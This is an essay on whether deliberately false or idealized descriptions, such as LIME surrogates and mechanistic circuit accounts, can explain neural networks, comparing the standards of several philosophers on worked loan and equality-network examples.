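A description that is false in places can still explain. For instance, physicists explain why halving the volume of a gas at a constant temperature doubles its pressure by assuming that the molecules take up practically no space and do not attract one another, which is not true of any real molecules.

A more accurate equation adds corrections for the forces between molecules. The first correction is proportional to the density of the gas and the second to the square of the density. If they are 1% and 0.01% at some density, they are 0.1% and 0.0001% at a tenth of that density. The forces therefore hardly affect the pressure of a thin gas, and setting them to zero makes this obvious. At high pressure the corrections become large, and physicists need a different law.

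An idealization is a deliberate falsehood that people keep because it helps to show what matters. Not every deliberate falsehood does this. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, contrasts the gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. To save computation, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. The assumption did not last, because it distorted something that made a difference to the result and so put too much of the blame on farms.

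The philosopher Michael Strevens holds that a good idealization distorts only what makes no difference to the thing explained. On this view, the ideal gas law explains by conveying the truth that forces between molecules don't matter in a thin gas. The more accurate equation, which includes those forces, also implies this truth, so some philosophers conclude that leaving them out is only a convenience.

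Angela Potochnik allows idealizations to distort real causes too. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher 2022) describes one of her examples. Vampire bats have to feed every night, and a bat that has found blood will share it with one that has not. Biologists explain how sharing could evolve by modelling it as a repeated game in which bats that return favours do better in the long run. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction affect how real bats evolve, but leaving them out makes the benefit of returning favours easier to see.

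Strevens would let a description of a network distort only details that don't affect the behaviour being explained. Potochnik would also accept a description that leaves out details affecting that behaviour, if it captures a real pattern that someone wants to understand.

### Rudin's objection and Fleisher's reply

Much of the argument about idealization in AI concerns surrogate models, simple models that researchers build to explain complicated ones. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a well-known method for building them, explains one decision at a time. It makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records the original model's decision on each, and fits a weighted sum of the input's features to the results. The features with the largest weights serve as the explanation. For a rejected loan application, the main feature might be high debt.

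Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that explanations of this kind "must be wrong" (quoted in Sullivan) and that people should stop using opaque models for high-stakes decisions. She thinks a model simple enough to understand directly would be about as accurate for many purposes.

Fleisher restates the objection as an argument:

1. A surrogate computes a different function from the original model.
2. The surrogate sometimes gives different answers from the original.
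3. If both of these are true, the surrogate probably doesn't provide much understanding of the original.
4. So surrogates don't provide much understanding.

He accepts premises 1 and 2. If a simple surrogate always agreed with the opaque model, people could use the surrogate instead. But he rejects premise 3, because the ideal gas law also misdescribes how real gases work and sometimes gives wrong answers, yet students who learn it understand gases better.

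Not every false model is like the gas law, so Fleisher describes three signs that a falsehood is an idealization, and finds all of them in LIME:

- **Simplification.** People can follow the model. Anyone with enough time could work out LIME's weighted sum with pen and paper.
- **Flagging.** An obviously false value, such as zero, marks something as unimportant. The gas law sets the forces between molecules to zero, and LIME greys out the parts of an image that had little influence.
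- **Focus.** The model isolates one causal pattern among many. LIME tries only small changes to the input, which are the changes a loan applicant is most likely to be able to make.

This is a good reply to the claim that no surrogate could ever explain anything, but it is less help in judging whether a particular surrogate does. Fleisher treats the signs as evidence only when the model also predicts well, and a misleading explanation can show all three signs. Sullivan cites experiments in which researchers made LIME and a similar method, SHAP, hide the feature that mattered most to a classifier. Such an explanation is simple and focused, and it falsely flags the hidden feature as unimportant.

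Fleisher also points out that we have no access to subatomic particles or the evolution of bats except through models, so we have to judge those models by their predictions and other general virtues. This applies less to neural networks, because researchers can change any input or activation and observe the result. If an explanation implies that something is irrelevant, they can often check.

### Sullivan's test

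Sullivan proposes to examine an idealized explanation in four stages:

1. **Purpose.** Decide what the explanation is for.
2. **Practice.** Identify the kind of idealization it uses and why that kind suits the purpose.
3. **Rules.** Turn the aims of that practice into a test that the explanation could fail.
4. **Presentation.** Check that its users understand its purpose and its limits.

The idealization succeeds only if it passes every stage and the stages fit together. Sullivan tries this with Strevens's standard and suggests three rules for the third stage. *Map* requires the surrogate to give the same output as the original on every input. *Elimination* requires the original's decision to stay the same when we remove any feature that the surrogate treats as irrelevant. *Prob* relaxes either rule by requiring it to hold only with a probability above some threshold.

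She concludes that LIME and SHAP are at considerable risk of failing. In one comparison, the best method agreed with the original model only about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. She knew of no experiment that tested elimination, but the successful attempts to hide important features suggest that the methods would not reliably pass such a test.

The rules can disagree. Suppose, for example, that a lender's model uses three yes-or-no features: low debt, high income and long employment. It approves applicants who have low debt and at least one of the other two. If we fit a weighted sum to all eight combinations, low debt gets a weight of 0.75, and the other two get 0.25 each. An explanation that reports only the top feature would be "it depends on debt", which amounts to a surrogate that approves everyone with low debt.

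| Applicant | Model | Surrogate | Could changing income or employment alter the model's decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High debt (four combinations) | reject | reject | no |
| Low debt only | reject | approve | yes |
| Low debt and one other (two combinations) | approve | approve | yes |
| Low debt and both others | approve | approve | yes, if both change |

The surrogate fails the map condition because it is wrong about one of the eight combinations. It agrees with the model on the other seven, or 87.5%, so it passes the relaxed version with a threshold of 80%. But if removing a feature means changing its value, elimination holds only for the four combinations with high debt, and the surrogate leaves out something relevant on the other four.

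"The model rejected you because of your debt" is a legitimate idealization for an applicant with high debt. It leaves out income and employment, which affect other decisions, but no change to them could have altered this one. But it is misleading to tell an approved applicant that "the model approved you because of your low debt", since low debt alone was not enough for approval.

The purpose matters even for the rejected applicant. Suppose she has high debt, low income and a new job. Her debt alone guaranteed rejection, but the model will still reject her if she pays it off. Sullivan distinguishes between helping people understand a decision and giving them recourse, which is advice on how to reverse it. Recourse also depends on how the features are connected outside the model. For example, moving to a better-paid job also resets the applicant's length of employment.

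### The same test on a circuit

Sullivan designed the test for surrogates, but it can be applied to circuits too. One suitable circuit is the curve detector in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Chris Olah and colleagues studied. According to Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, the researchers found it by generating images that strongly activated individual neurons, grouping neurons that responded to similar things, and tracing the connections between the groups back to the input. The circuit spans five early layers and has about 50,000 parameters, but a short description covers its main steps. Some neurons respond to simple striped patterns, later ones combine these into lines and rough curves, and others combine those into full curves.

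The purpose of the description is to understand how this network detects curves, and its audience is other researchers, who know that a few sentences can't cover 50,000 parameters. The description therefore easily passes the stages about purpose and presentation.

The description also follows the rules fairly well. It leaves out the colour of a curve and whether the curve is filled in. When the researchers tested the neurons on artificial images, changing these features made no difference, as elimination requires. One of the researchers then set the weights of a new circuit by hand, following the description. The new circuit's responses to the same images were much like the original's but not identical, which supports a relaxed version of map but not the strict one.

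Elimination is harder to apply to the weights that the description leaves out. The hand-built circuit suggests that a network can detect curves without them, but InceptionV1 might still rely on them. To find out, researchers would have to remove those weights from InceptionV1 and check whether its curve detectors still worked.

### What counts as a mistake

We also need slightly false descriptions to say that a network has made a mistake. Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that part of a network represents a property only if that part can also misrepresent it. Interchange interventions can cause such errors, but networks also seem to make them without intervention.

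Suppose the items in the equality task are digits from 0 to 9, and a network compares the pairs correctly with one exception. When the second pair is (3, 8), the network enters the state it normally enters when the second pair matches. This happens on 100 of the 10,000 possible inputs, and the network answers all 100 incorrectly. The natural explanation is that it treats 3 and 8 as a matching pair.

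But we could also describe the network with a more complicated algorithm, in which *B*₂ is 1 if the second pair matches or is (3, 8). This algorithm gives the network's answer on all 10,000 inputs. Under this description, the network's state on (3, 8) is correct, because the pair is "matching or (3, 8)". The network still gives the wrong answer to the equality task, but it no longer misrepresents anything.

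So to say that the network misrepresents the pair, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm, which describes the network correctly on 99% of inputs, over the complicated one, which describes it correctly on all of them. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this, although on their own definition the network strictly implements only the complicated algorithm. If we always preferred the most accurate description, no part of a network could misrepresent its input and so, on many philosophical accounts, no part could represent anything either. This gives approximationists such as Smolensky an argument that doesn't depend on how hard it is to find exact descriptions.

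Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest two possible reasons to prefer the simpler algorithm. The larger system might treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it, or simpler algorithms might generally lead to better predictions.

Simplicity alone doesn't settle the matter. "It compares the pairs but mistakes 3 and 8 for a match" is about as long as "it checks whether the second pair matches or is (3, 8)", and the two give the same information about the 10,000 inputs. But they lead us to expect different things in other cases. If the network reads handwritten digits, it may confuse 3 with 8 because they look alike, and clearer handwriting should then remove the exception. Further training on correct answers would probably also remove it and leave the rest of the procedure in place. If so, the simpler algorithm describes what training is moving the network towards, and we are justified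 in calling the exception a mistake.

The pattern of exceptions matters as well. Suppose instead that the network also treats all neighbouring digits, such as 4 and 5, as a match. It is better to say that the network accurately represents closeness than that it represents sameness and is wrong about 18 of the 90 pairs that don't match, because "the digits are at most 1 apart" is nearly as short as "the digits are the same" and fits every pair. A preference for simple algorithms therefore doesn't justify calling every exception an error. The case for misrepresentation is strongest when the exceptions are few and no short rule covers them.

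A wrong answer doesn't always come from a misrepresentation, either. The hand-built equality network wrongly outputs no for 0, 1, 0.5 and 0.504. Its two units for the second pair have unequal values, 0 and 0.004, which correctly represent the pair as different. The error arises later, when the network combines the two differences.

### Competing standards

Researchers and philosophers have proposed several standards for deciding which false or incomplete descriptions are acceptable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set four conditions for explanations in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks by their internal workings:

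- **Model-level.** The explanation is about the network, not about a larger product that might add tools or combine several networks.
- **Ontic.** It refers to things that really exist in the network, not to useful fictions.
- **Causal-mechanistic.** It follows the causes from input to output, step by step and without gaps.
- **Falsifiable.** Some possible result would count against it.

An explanation can meet the ontic condition and still be inexact, as long as it is about the network's real workings. The condition would exclude LIME's weighted sum, which need not correspond to anything inside the network, but not the account of the curve detector. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast ontic explanations with ones that rely on idealizations. For example, they count the explanation of grokking in terms of competing circuits as non-ontic because it uses a hypothesised measure of the circuits' efficiency.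 But they also think the right precision depends on what people want to do with an explanation, and they treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, depending on how closely the explanation's intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer.

Kästner and Crook want researchers to explain networks as biologists explain organisms, by dividing the behaviour into simpler functions, finding the part that performs each one, and, where possible, rebuilding the mechanism from what they have learned. Rabiza adds in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* that matching functions to parts commits researchers to showing that something in the system performs each function. The part can be spread across many neurons.

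Kästner and Crook object that LIME reveals too little, even when it is right. Their example is CLIP, an image model that classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on the apple. Highlighting the label would correctly show that it mattered, but not why. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that responded to both images and text, which made the error easy to explain and to predict in other images.

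Proportionality is a standard for how much detail an explanation should include. Stephen Yablo illustrated it with a pigeon that has been trained to peck at anything red and pecks at a scarlet card. Saying that it pecked because the card was red gives the right amount of detail. "Scarlet" would be too specific, since the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson card, and "coloured" would be too general, since it would not have pecked at a blue one. James Woodward, who developed the interventionist account of causation that Geiger, Harding and Icard use, defends a similar requirement.

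Finally, Potochnik's standard depends on purpose. On her view, as Fleisher presents it, a complex system contains many causal patterns, and a good explanation picks out the ones its audience cares about, so there need not be a single best explanation for everyone.

### Three explanations of one answer

These standards can disagree even about a very simple case. The hand-built equality network answers no to 1011, and here are three possible explanations:

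- **Counting.** The number of ones is odd.
- **Comparing.** The network checks each pair, finds that exactly one of them matches, and so answers no.
- **Numerical.** The first hidden layer is (1, 0, 0, 0), the second is (1, 0, 1, 0), and the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which is above 0.

All three are true statements about this input, but the standards rank them differently:

| Standard | Counting | Comparing | Numerical |
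|---|---|---|---|
| Values match the network's at each layer | fails | partly passes | passes |
| Every function has a part that performs it | fails | passes | incomplete |
| Proportionality | passes | passes | too specific |
| Purpose: checking the sixteen binary answers by hand | best | good | too long |
| Purpose: finding inputs that fool the network | no help | misleading | most useful |

The numerical explanation scores best on Ayonrinde and Jaburi's measure of faithfulness because it gives every activation exactly. The comparing explanation matches the first hidden layer but gives no values for the second. Kästner and Crook would probably prefer the comparing explanation, since each of its steps corresponds to a part of the network. The first hidden layer checks the pairs, and the later units check whether the results agree. The numerical explanation lists what the parts do on one input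 but doesn't identify their functions. The counting explanation meets neither standard because no part of this network counts.

Proportionality rules out the numerical explanation for the same reason it rules out "scarlet". The input 0111 produces (0, 1, 0, 0) in the first hidden layer, and the answer is still no. But proportionality doesn't distinguish between the other two explanations if we apply it only to the input. On binary items, the number of ones is odd if and only if exactly one pair matches, so any change to the input that changes whether one condition holds also changes whether the other does.

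The best explanation for a particular purpose may be yet another one. Someone who only has to check the sixteen answers can do it most quickly by counting ones. Someone who wants to know whether an attacker could fool the network with other numbers needs the weights, including the 0.99. Like the Dutch nitrogen model, the comparing explanation is false about the very thing this person wants to know.

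Some of this disagreement disappears if we separate how a network works from how much of its working we need to know. Our purpose can determine how much detail to include and which errors to tolerate, but it can't make counting a correct account of how this network reached its answer. Someone checking the answers can count the ones without believing that the network does. Counting fails the mechanistic standards as an account of the process, but those standards don't settle how much detail about the real parts to keep. Proportionality can help us choose the level of detail if we apply it to those parts as well as to the input. We can then treat the activations (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) as the same cause, because both indicate that only the first pair differs and both have the same effect on the rest of the network.
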